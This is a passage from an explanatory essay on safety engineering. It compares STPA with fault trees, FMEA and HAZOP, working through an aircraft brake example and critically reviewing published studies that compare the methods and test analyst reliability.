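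The cut sets are useful even without numbers. The set {H} contains one event, so the hydraulic supply is a single point of failure. The two events in {A, B} are failures of identical equipment, so the analyst should ask whether one cause could produce both.

To calculate a probability, the analyst needs one for each basic event. The figures here are invented. Suppose each channel fails to send the command on one landing in 10,000, and the hydraulic supply fails on one in a million. If the failures are independent, then

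P(A and B) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

P(no braking) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

The sum overcounts because all three failures could happen on the same landing, but the error is only about 10⁻¹⁴. Hydraulic failure accounts for 99% of the total, so engineers who could make only one improvement would make hydraulic failure less likely.

A fault tree covers only its own top event. Braking during a normal takeoff, which is UCA-2 in the STPA, needs a second tree with different gates. If either channel can apply the brakes alone, an OR gate joins the channels, and adding the second channel roughly doubles the chance of unwanted braking. The designers could require a command from both channels before the brakes come on, but then the brakes would not come on at landing if either channel failed to send its command.

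### Common-cause failures

The calculation assumed that the two channels fail independently. In practice they may run the same code, share a power supply and have the same technician. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. Engineers call such events common-cause failures.

The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that share a cause with the others. If a tenth of channel failures do, β is 0.1, and the calculation becomes:

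| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both channels fail from a shared cause | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Both channels fail separately | (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² = 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The hydraulic supply fails | 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The result is eleven times higher than before, and the shared cause now accounts for 91% of it. The best improvement now is to make the channels less alike, for example by having different teams write their software. A third identical channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too.

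In NASA's example the effect is larger. If three components each fail independently with probability 10⁻³, all three fail with probability 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures have a common cause, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁵, 10,000 times higher. The weak point is β, because engineers estimate it from past failures of similar equipment, and a new design has no such record.

### Three rows of an FMEA

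Once an FMEA team has listed how each part can fail, it often scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that nobody is likely to catch the problem in time. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which teams use to decide what to fix first. These scores for the brakes are invented:

| Part and failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
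|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSCU channel sends no command | The other channel brakes, with no backup | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Wheel speed sensor reads zero while the wheel turns | The BSCU may infer a stop and release the brakes | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Hydraulic supply loses pressure | No wheel braking; the aircraft may overrun | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The FMEA's sensor row resembles the STPA scenario in which anti-skid operation makes the wheel speed read zero. The sensor works correctly in that scenario, so the scenario isn't one of the sensor's failure modes. The FMEA could still lead to a safe design, depending on the fix chosen for the broken sensor. Checking wheel speed against the inertial reference unit would address both problems, but adding a second sensor to the same wheel would address only the broken sensor.

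Another limit of FMEA, as Stamatelatos and colleagues note, is that it considers one fault at a time. The first row has low severity because the second channel can take over, but no row covers the loss of both. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a matrix for pairs of faults, but it suits only small systems, since 1,000 failure modes produce 499,500 pairs.

The risk priority number is a product of ordinal scores, which rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

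The ranking can therefore depend on how a team labels its scale. In the table, the sensor ranks above the hydraulic supply, 84 to 80. If another team kept the occurrence levels in the same order but labeled them 3, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 5, the sensor would get 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 and the hydraulic supply 10 × 3 × 4 = 120. The order would reverse even though the brakes were the same. A frequent nuisance with scores of 2, 8 and 5 would also get 80, the same as a complete loss of braking. In 2019 the North American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with a table of action priorities in their joint FMEA handbook.

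An FMEA can use real probabilities instead. In NASA's example, two amplifiers work in parallel, and each fails with probability 10⁻³. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes "open", which is harmless while the other works. The analysts treat the remaining 10% as critical, so the probability that a single failure disables the system is 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for many years. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and the result was so low that it discouraged NASA from such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

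In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) says that FMEA solves maintenance problems that no other method can, such as planning spare parts for equipment that may have millions of components. He adds that it cannot reliably find every hazard, and that some of its users refuse to accept this.

### HAZOP's guide words

HAZOP came from the chemical company ICI in the 1960s. The team takes one section of a plant, describes its intended operation, and combines quantities such as flow or pressure with a fixed list of guide words. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action to take. Applied to the brakes' hydraulic pressure, the guide words might give:

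| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | No pressure at the brakes after touchdown |
| More | Too much pressure, so the wheels lock |
| Less | Too little pressure |
| Reverse | Fluid flows back towards the pump |
| As well as | Air in the line as well as fluid |
| Part of | Pressure on the left side only |
| Other than | The wrong fluid in the line |
| Early, late | Pressure arrives seconds after it should |

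Several of these guide words match the unsafe control actions for the autobrake. "No" corresponds to UCA-1, "less" to UCA-5, "part of" to UCA-6 and "late" to UCA-3. UCA-2, braking during a normal takeoff, is easier to miss because the guide words do not specify the context, so the team would have to examine takeoff as a separate phase.

Leveson calls HAZOP "very powerful" because teams look for deviations as well as failures. But HAZOP defines deviations relative to the design intent, so it can miss a hazard when the intent itself is wrong. At Warsaw, the software withheld the brakes until the wheels were turning fast enough, as its designers intended. A HAZOP team studying only the software would have found no deviation, but a team studying the aircraft's deceleration could have identified late deceleration as a deviation and looked for its cause.

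### The decomposition objection

Leveson and Thomas argue that all these methods depend on breaking a system or its behaviour into pieces, studying the pieces separately and combining the results. This works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, do not affect each other through feedback loops, and interact in ways that analysts can understand one pair at a time. In a chain of events, each event must follow directly from the ones before it. Calculating probabilities also requires failures to be random, in the sense that statistics can describe how often they occur.

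The brakes violate each of these conditions. Anti-skid and autobrake can each pass their own tests and still interfere with each other when they run together. The interference also forms a loop, in which the BSCU's command slows the wheel, the wheel's speed goes back to the BSCU, and the BSCU changes its command. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops, because otherwise a system's failure would appear as its own cause. When analysts trace a wrong wheel speed signal under this rule, they include faults inside the sensor but not the BSCU's own command. They can still add the interference as a basic event, but only if they have already identified it some other way.

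Software does not fail at random either. If the BSCU cannot recognise a landing on a flooded runway, it will miss every landing of that kind. Its probability of error is the probability of landing on such a runway, which engineers can estimate only if they already know about the problem. Leveson similarly argues that operators of automated systems often do the wrong thing because they misunderstand the system's state, as the pilots in Moscow did.

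Leveson and Thomas also point out that, before the two aircraft battery malfunctions of 2013, the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The malfunctions are good evidence that the estimate was wrong but weaker evidence against fault trees, because any calculation would fail with an input that far off.

Other engineers share some of these concerns. Ladkin lists accidents and incidents that the usual methods did not anticipate. In 2005 a software error made a Boeing 777 pitch unexpectedly after it left Perth. In 2008 the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 accepted data spikes from a faulty unit as real, and the aircraft's sudden movements injured people on board. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that specialists from aviation authorities saw gaps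 in how current assessments cover human factors and losses that occur without any failure.

### What the older methods can include

The objection is less convincing as a claim about what a fault tree can contain. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow software errors, human errors and any other relevant event. They also use "fault" more broadly than "failure". A relay that closes at the wrong time because of a bad signal has not failed, but its state is a fault and belongs in the tree. Under another of their rules, the analyst assumes that a component works normally if its normal operation would pass the problem on. This rule covers a BSCU that withholds the brakes as its programmers intended.

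Thinking small can even lead an analyst to the Warsaw scenario. If a channel sends no command, the immediate cause is either that it received a touchdown signal and did not respond, or that it received no touchdown signal. Thomas's formal procedure for STPA scenarios begins with nearly the same division, between unsafe controller behaviour and unsafe feedback. An analyst who considers the missing signal has to ask what could cause it, and hydroplaning is one answer.

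Suppose that on one landing in 10,000 a flooded runway hides the touchdown from both channels. This adds a minimal cut set with probability 10⁻⁴, nine times the total for everything else in the tree, including common-cause failures. Leaving it out could therefore matter more than any error in the arithmetic.

Some conventions make such omissions more likely. NASA's guide recommends stopping at the level where failure data exist and, with some exceptions, omitting wiring faults because they are rare. An analyst who followed this advice would leave out the wiring error that loses the Brake command in the STPA. The guide also notes that analysts generally omit errors of commission, in which a person takes a harmful action, because the possibilities are hard to limit and their probabilities are hard to estimate. The Moscow pilots' decision to add power was an error of this kind. These omissions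 keep the tree manageable and allow the analyst to calculate a result, but the logic of a fault tree doesn't require them.

Errors of omission are easier to include. Suppose the pilots can brake manually through the same hydraulic supply, and that they fail to do so in time on one in 100 landings when the BSCU has sent no command. An AND gate then joins their error to the loss of both channels:

P(no braking) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻² × (10⁻⁵ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

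Including the pilots reduces the total, again without the flooded runway, to a tenth of its earlier value. The figure of one in 100 must apply to pilots whose automatic brakes have just failed, perhaps without a warning, so figures for ordinary landings would be too optimistic. The tree can include this dependence, but analysts need another way to work out what the pilots would know and believe. STPA prompts them to do that when they examine the crew's process model.

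Common-cause analysis also answers part of the objection about independence. It can cover the Mars Polar Lander's backup computer, which ran the same code as the main one. For an error in that code, the beta factor (β) would be close to 1. The beta factor accounts for a shared error without showing what the error is, so it improves the risk estimate more than it helps a programmer.

In the software version of FMEA, the team lists functions, variables or messages instead of physical parts, and asks what would happen if each were missing, wrong or late. A team that did this for the lander might have asked what would happen if a touchdown flag were true during the descent. Leveson writes that attempts to extend the older methods to software have not been successful in practice, but she cites no study for this.

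In one such extension, Bozzano and colleagues built formal models of several brake designs, added failure modes, and had a program generate the fault trees as lists of minimal cut sets. In the published example they worked from, a flaw that broke the requirement that the braking modes exclude each other was found only in the third version of the design. Their analysis showed that engineers could have detected it in the second. But the program can combine only what the model contains. Their model treats each wheel as either stopped or rolling, so it cannot represent a hydroplaning wheel that turns too slowly to indicate a landing.

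Ladkin accepts that the older methods, as engineers usually practise them, miss too much. But he thinks incremental improvements could help a lot, starting with a way to check whether an FMEA or fault tree is complete, which traditional practice lacks. In about 2000 his group reworked a well-known fault tree for a pressure tank. They first analysed the causes in the tank's control loops, then converted the result into a tree that he considers more complete than the published versions. This suggests that engineers could use control loops to find causes and keep fault trees for combining them and calculating probabilities.

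The timing of the analysis is harder to change. Leveson argues that the older methods need a fairly detailed design, and by then changes are expensive. Stamatelatos and colleagues reply in part that engineers can build a fault tree during design with generic data, though they often overlook this use. Even then, analysts need to know roughly which parts exist and how they connect, whereas an STPA team can start with less information.

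The table compares the methods in their usual forms:

| | Fault tree | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One unwanted event | Each part | Each section's intended operation | Losses and hazards |
| Model needed | Design showing how parts depend on each other | List of parts and their functions | Plant drawings and operating conditions | Control structure |
| Unit of analysis | Event | Failure mode | Deviation | Control action in a context |
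| Software | Basic events, if analysts think of them | Separate software version | Mostly a cause of, or safeguard against, deviations | Controller with a process model |
| People | Mainly errors of omission | Little, unless the team analyses tasks | Causes of deviations, and safeguards | Controllers with mental models |
| Combinations of causes | Systematic, through gates and cut sets | One fault at a time | Only when the team raises them | In scenarios, without an exhaustive search |
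| Probabilities | Yes, given data | Scores or failure rates | Not without another method | No |
| Earliest use | Outline design | Once the team knows the main parts or functions | Once drawings exist | Concept |
| Output | Minimal cut sets and a probability | Ranked list of failure modes | List of deviations and actions | Constraints and loss scenarios |

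## Does the method find more hazards than fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that many people have compared STPA with the older methods, and that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more. The additional scenarios often involved software or no failure at all. In some comparisons, an accident had already happened that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. They also write that STPA took much less time and money. For evidence, they refer readers to talks at MIT's own STAMP workshops.

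These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single counterexample refutes "all", but showing that STPA finds more requires a fair count of findings, and showing that it takes less work requires a record of the hours. Published comparisons contradict "all", give some support to "more", and have mixed results on hours.

### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, knew of no earlier controlled experiment on the question. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once:

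| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| TCAS | Group A | Group C | Group B |

With this arrangement, one strong group or one easy system is less likely to favour a single method. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and they did not know the hypotheses. At the end of each session, the group merged its members' lists into one report of software safety requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored these reports:

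| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (mean) | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage (mean) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coverage (median) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minutes (mean) | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Coverage is the share of requirement types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, that a report included. In their text, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner mistakenly present median coverage as mean coverage, which makes fault trees look weaker than they were.

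STPA scored highest on both measures. Its advantage in effectiveness was statistically significant over both FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001). But the 21 students produced only nine reports, three for each method, so one unusually productive session could have changed a method's average considerably.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also define "recall" unusually, as the number of requirements in a report divided by the total from all three methods. The term normally means the share of all real problems that an analyst finds. The three averages add up to exactly 1. If two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it only once, the sum would be greater than 1. The total therefore included duplicates, unless no two groups found the same requirement, which is unlikely. "Recall" is then only each method's share of everything the students wrote down. It shows that the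 STPA groups wrote more, but not whether they found what the other groups found.

The formula also counts a trivial or mistaken requirement the same as a vital one. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured the STPA reports. On the other hand, the few students who already knew some safety analysis had learned fault trees or FMEA.

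The STPA groups wrote longer reports and needed 23% more time than the FMEA groups and 32% more than the fault tree groups. STPA's recall was 36% higher than FMEA's and 92% higher than that of fault trees, but its recall per minute of work was 10% and 45% higher.

However, the two-hour limit may have put STPA at a disadvantage. The published mean, median and standard deviation fit only one set of whole-minute times for the STPA sessions: 112, 115 and 120. One group therefore seems to have used the whole two hours. By the same calculation, every fault tree and FMEA group finished more than 20 minutes early.

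The students considered STPA more applicable to software than FMEA, but they were less comfortable with STPA's diagrams and tables. When asked whether the diagrams and tables were easy to understand, they most often gave a neutral answer for STPA and agreed strongly for the other two methods. Overall, the three methods did not differ significantly in ease of use.

### A collision avoidance system for cars

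In *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) analysed a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. They found 14 inadequate commands or events and 22 associated hazards, 16 of which they rated catastrophic. They suggested that STPA might help analysts with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards.

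Three years later, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) provided a way to check this by applying FMEA to the same system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. Armin Beer, a consultant with experience of FMEA on railway signalling, worked from the same documents without looking at the STPA results and listed 21 hazards.

Sulaman then matched the two lists, and Beer reviewed the matches:

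| | STPA hazards | FMEA hazards |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 11 | 13 |
| On one list only | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

The first row has two different numbers because some STPA hazards match two FMEA entries. Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards and 9 unique to STPA in their text, but their matching table lists 11 unique to STPA.

Several of the hazards that only the STPA identified involve the car braking when it should not, for example after a false collision assessment. This fits the method, which requires analysts to ask when giving each command would be unsafe. Only Beer listed an attacker who imitates a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. The braking failure, which the STPA missed, could cause a crash. Beer gave it the highest severity score, and its risk priority number of 80 was the highest in his table.

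This contradicts the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. It also counts against the view that FMEA can't deal with software, since five of the eight hazards that only the FMEA found involved software. Neither analyst found any hazards involving human error.

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other. The counts are consistent with this. Of the 19 hazards that appeared on only one list, 11 were on STPA's and 8 were on the other. If each had been equally likely to appear on either list, STPA would have led by at least that much about a third of the time.

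The overlap also gives a rough estimate of recall in its usual sense. Merging the FMEA entries that match the same STPA hazard leaves 19 separate hazards. The STPA included 11 of these, or 58%. The FMEA included 11 of the STPA's 22, or 50%. If the analyses were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the system had about

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

hazards, including 8 that nobody found. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious and both analysts will have found those.

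Sulaman and colleagues found STPA's lists of causes more detailed than FMEA's, especially for signals that are missing, wrong or late. In the FMEA, Beer often gave a broad cause such as a software defect. The extra detail could matter more to a designer than the number of hazards, though many of the STPA causes are general phrases such as "communication error (no signal)" that Sulaman repeated from one hazard to the next.

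The comparison has two main weaknesses. Each method had essentially one analyst, so it is impossible to tell whether a difference came from the method or the person. The STPA also departed from the handbook's later rules by listing "System dysfunction due to failure of object detection system" as a hazard, when it describes a faulty part and belongs among the causes. A more experienced STPA team might well have asked what happens if the driver's manual braking has no effect, since Thomas's procedure for step four includes a class for commands that never reach the process. A more experienced FMEA team might also have found more.

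### Container carriers and a fertiliser plant

Leveson makes a similar complaint about published comparisons with HAZOP. In her 2026 article, she writes that the HAZOP teams are usually experts while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly, and that the systems analyzed are often very simple.

Her complaint partly applies to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023), by Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues at VTT, a Finnish research centre. They studied driverless carriers that move containers around a port on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians. Two researchers with several years of HAZOP experience carried out the HAZOP. Three others carried out the STPA, and only their leader had used STPA before. The teams were not fully independent, because they agreed on a common description of the system and exchanged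 some ideas at the start.

The two teams found mostly similar scenarios in a similar amount of time. Many of the dangers came from late or out-of-order commands, which both methods prompt analysts to look for. HAZOP teams may also add their own guide words, which could help with autonomous machines, but the HAZOP team in this comparison did not think of any useful ones.

Heikkilä and colleagues did see HAZOP's reliance on the design intent as an important difference. A carrier could carry out every command correctly and still be in danger because the designers had not considered some condition on the road, and HAZOP gives little help with such a flaw. A HAZOP team may also overlook whether the controller receives feedback that its command worked. They compared the methods using the teams' experience, not counts, so the study doesn't show how often these gaps matter.

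A 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant is a better test, because something later went wrong at the plant. Leveson describes the study in detail and calls it the most scientific and useful comparison with HAZOP.

Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team analysed the system that removes carbon dioxide from the process gas. The team included specialists from several fields, its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The analysis produced 436 actions, mostly about matters such as interlocks, alarms, procedures and loss of flow. None of them covered the need to close the seal gas supply valve when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and the lack of this requirement was one contributing cause.

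After the fire, an expert STPA team analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. It could ask questions, but the answers had to come from material that existed before the plant opened. According to Leveson, the team identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the company had since discovered. It had less than half the HAZOP team's people and time, and it knew less about the plant. The STPA team also found conflicts between controllers, missing feedback, and mistaken assumptions by operators that the HAZOP had not adequately covered.

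This is the strongest single result in STPA's favour, because the STPA team did not know about the flaw beforehand, the HAZOP was a credible comparison, and the flaw was real. The valve did what its designers had specified, and STPA's developers say the older methods miss flaws of this kind.

The main problem is that Jamal and colleagues studied a plant where the HAZOP had already missed a flaw, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that flaw. Suppose each method gives a team an even chance of finding any given flaw. Of the flaws that HAZOP missed, STPA teams will then find half and the HAZOP teams will have found none, even though the methods are equally good. The same reasoning applies to the handbook's statement that only STPA found the cause of some earlier accidents. The reverse test would be to find a system where something went wrong after engineers had used STPA on it, and give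 it to a HAZOP team that did not know what had happened.

A single accident is also a small sample, because a team with only a one-in-four chance of finding the missing requirement could still have found it.

Leveson doesn't say how many findings STPA produced, so readers can't tell whether the missing requirement stood out or was one item in a long list. She also doesn't say whether the HAZOP team found anything that the STPA team missed, or who answered the STPA team's questions. Someone who knew about the fire could have given hints without meaning to, even while using only old documents. The study also has ties to STPA's developers. Its authors appear to include John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, although her reference list garbles their names.

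### Comparisons by STPA's developers

Leveson's own early comparison, in her 2004 report, used TCAS II, a version of the aircraft system that the Stuttgart students later analysed. MITRE, a research organisation, had built a fault tree for TCAS II under contract to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for one hazard, a near collision in mid-air. Leveson compared STPA with this tree, which she called the best she had seen for a complex system with a lot of software.

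She reported that STPA covered more unsafe control actions and followed their causes further. MITRE's analysts stopped one branch at a pilot's wrong response to the traffic display, because they regarded it as a human factors issue. An STPA analyst would go on to ask what information was missing, wrong or misleading, and why. Another branch ended with TCAS not issuing a message, but its designers had replaced that message years before certification with a "reversal", an instruction to change the avoidance manoeuvre. Leveson's team examined why TCAS might not issue a reversal when the other aircraft ignored its own instructions.

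The tree also omitted the sequence behind the Lake Constance collision, in which a pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller and followed the controller. STPA treats such conflicts as a standard problem of coordination between two controllers. But Leveson already knew about the collision and warned that hindsight might have influenced the analysis.

Part of the difference came from where the analysts chose to stop. MITRE's team had started from incorrect control actions, as an STPA team would, and Leveson acknowledged that much of the STPA could be drawn as a fault tree. She thought STPA was more complete because it gave analysts criteria for what to look for, while a fault tree depended on their imagination. Her explanation is reasonable, but a team that chooses a published tree to compare against and then extends its own analysis has an advantage whatever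 method it uses.

Other comparisons from the same circle also favour STPA:

- Ishimatsu, Leveson, Thomas and several Japanese colleagues studied the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. As Sulaman and colleagues summarise the study, STPA covered every cause in the fault trees used for certification and added others involving software, system design and integration.
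- Fleming, Leveson, Thomas and others studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans where the usual separation rules would prevent it. They derived 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents.
- Leveson, Fleming, Thomas and others compared STPA with the ARP 4761 process on aircraft wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, they found hazards that the older process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

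The additions could all be valuable, and a requirement that nobody had written down is useful however an analyst finds it. But these analysts were studying systems that others had already analysed. The ARP 4761 brake analysis was also only a worked example, so it may leave out things that engineers on a real aircraft would include.

A project at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada had a similar design, though its author was not one of STPA's developers. *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012) applies STPA to the computers that shut down the reactors in an emergency. Ontario Power Generation, which runs the station, already had fault trees and an FMEA for these computers and wanted to know whether newer methods could improve on them. The answer to that question doesn't show which method is better to start with.

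The table compares the circumstances of the main studies:

| Comparison | STPA analysts | Ties to STPA's developers | Real accident as a test | Findings that STPA missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student experiment | Beginners | None apparent | No | Not reported |
| Car collision avoidance | Limited experience | None apparent | No | 8 |
| Container carriers | One of three had used STPA | None apparent | No | Not counted |
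| Fertiliser plant | Experts | Thomas appears to be an author | Yes, unknown to the team | None mentioned by Leveson |
| TCAS II | Leveson's team | Leveson ran it | Yes, but known to the team | None reported |
| Cargo spacecraft | Team with Leveson and Thomas | Both are authors | None mentioned by Sulaman and colleagues | None |

STPA's developers and their collaborators report large advantages for the method. Independent researchers report a smaller advantage or similar results. The developers may judge their own method generously, choose systems that suit it, or publish mainly their successes. They are also probably much better at using it. The published studies can't separate the effects of bias and skill. STPA, like fault trees, should not be judged by the work of students with two hours of training.

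Even on the second explanation, the handbook's claim would need a qualification, because companies do not usually have experts such as Leveson or Thomas on the team. If STPA must be applied by experts to find everything the older methods find, a company whose engineers are new to STPA would be unwise to drop its existing FMEA.

### Time and cost

The evidence on time is thin. Four studies compare it:

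| Comparison | Time needed for STPA |
|---|---|
| Student experiment | 23% more than FMEA and 32% more than fault trees |
| Car collision avoidance | About the same as FMEA |
| Container carriers | About the same as HAZOP |
| Fertiliser plant | Less than half that of HAZOP, with less than half the people |

Only Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give times in minutes. Sulaman and colleagues estimated the time afterwards. Heikkilä and colleagues don't say whether "time" means the duration of the analysis or the total hours of work. If it means duration, the three people on the STPA team spent about 50% more hours in total than the two on the HAZOP team.

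The same ambiguity favours STPA at the fertiliser plant. With less than half the people for less than half the time, the STPA team would have used less than a quarter of the HAZOP team's working hours. But the HAZOP team had to find and document problems throughout the system before it opened, which resulted in 436 actions. Without a similar list from the STPA team, we can't tell which method does the whole job in less working time.

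STPA might plausibly save time on large systems. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues argue that many of the failures in an FMEA never lead to a hazard, while an STPA team can stop refining a scenario once it has an acceptable solution. The saving should therefore grow with the number of parts in the system. In small student exercises it would be barely noticeable, and the time needed to learn an unfamiliar method could easily outweigh it.

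Comparisons can also leave out some of the work. In 2014, Sulaman and colleagues needed one week for the first part of their STPA and two weeks for the search for causes, with other work in between. These figures apply only if a detailed functional diagram already exists. Drawing one is a large part of STPA, and the quality of their results depended on the diagram. They also stopped before deriving any constraints or safety requirements. A company budgeting for STPA would have to add both tasks and training.

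However, none of these figures includes what a company saves by finding a flaw early. If an STPA team working from an early concept prevents one major redesign, the savings could pay for many weeks of analysis. These savings are real in principle but hard to measure, because nobody knows what the redesign would have cost or whether another method would have found the flaw in time.

Leveson has become more cautious since the handbook. In her 2026 article, she still says that STPA was less expensive in comparisons in other industries, particularly once people had experience with it, but she adds that its cost needs to be compared with that of HAZOP.

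### Does a longer list make a system safer?

Most of these studies count findings, but they count different things. Leveson and Thomas's claim is about causal scenarios, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted software requirements, Sulaman and colleagues counted hazards, and the HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant counted actions. An analyst can increase any of these numbers by splitting one problem into several. In their 2014 analysis, Sulaman and colleagues listed a wrong calculation of brake pressure twice, once for a missing signal about the car and once for a missing signal about the obstacle. They noted that only the causes differed, not the hazards. Another analyst could have listed one hazard with two causes, which would have made the total 21, the same as the FMEA's.

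Long lists also take effort to manage, and trivial items can hide important ones. Sulaman and colleagues defined an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. This is a better standard than list length, but someone must judge each item's relevance without knowing which method produced it.

The fertiliser plant shows the limits of counting most clearly. Many of the 436 actions probably made the plant safer, but one missing requirement still contributed to a fire. For that accident, even a list of ten items would have been more useful if it had included the valve.

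In her 2004 report, Leveson described three ways to evaluate hazard analysis. Researchers can compare an analysis with what happens when the system is commissioned and used, check which methods could have found the causes of known incidents, or apply different methods to the same system and compare the causes they find. Leveson used the third approach because she lacked the data for the others. Most later researchers have also used it, and it is the easiest to arrange, but it doesn't show which differences between the lists of causes would have mattered.

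A better test would use systems with flaws that the organisers already know about but the analysts don't. The organisers would choose the systems without regard to which method had missed the flaws, and several expert teams would use each method with the same documents and the same number of hours. Independent reviewers would then score the reports. The test would also need a fairly large number of flaws. Suppose the STPA teams found seven flaws that the HAZOP teams missed, and the HAZOP teams found two that the STPA teams missed. If the methods were equally good and the flaws independent, STPA would do at least that well about 9% of the time. With 21 flaws against 6, the same ratio, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

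## Do different analysts reach the same results?

In several of the comparisons between methods, only one person or team used each method, so the differences could have come from the people. To separate the two, researchers have to give several analysts the same method and the same system. They can then measure:

- inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between different analysts
- intra-rater reliability, which is agreement between an analyst's results and the same analyst's results on another occasion
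- criterion-referenced validity, which is agreement with a reference analysis, usually by experts

If analysts disagree widely, the safety of a design depends partly on who analysed it. But analysts can also agree and be wrong. At Moerdijk, the operators and designers both wrongly believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers often score agreement with signal detection theory, which has roots in work on radar. Suppose analysts consider 100 combinations of a brake command and a context, and a reference analysis marks 20 of them as unsafe. An analyst also marks 20, and 12 of these match the reference:

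| | Unsafe in the reference | Safe in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst marks as unsafe | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Analyst marks as safe | 8 misses | 72 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6, and the false alarm rate is 8/(8 + 72) = 0.1. The analyst and the reference agree in 84 of 100 cases, but that figure is misleading because an analyst who marked nothing would agree with the reference in 80.

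The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by using all four numbers. With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections, it is

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. In this example, the MCC is (864 − 64)/1,600 = 0.5. To compare two analysts, researchers treat one analyst's results as the reference. The choice of reference doesn't affect the MCC, because changing it only swaps misses and false alarms.

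The scores depend on how many harmless combinations are on the list. Adding 100 that both analyses rejected would lower the false alarm rate to 0.04 and raise the MCC to 0.56, but the analyst would still have missed the same eight hazards.

### A direct test of STPA

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used signal detection theory to test STPA and two other methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. With Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL), analysts consider what could go wrong if links between tasks, people or information break. With the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), they identify risks in individual tasks and risks that emerge when tasks affect each other. Participants applied the methods on two occasions.

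STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The three methods did not differ significantly on either measure. In a later study, the same researchers described a correlation of 0.2 as weak and 0.5 as moderate. On that scale, the example analyst who missed 8 of 20 hazards would be at the upper end of the weak-to-moderate range.

Hulme and colleagues measured reliability by whether people could repeat their own work, and did not test agreement between analysts. People who can't reproduce their own results seem unlikely to reproduce each other's, but this is an inference.

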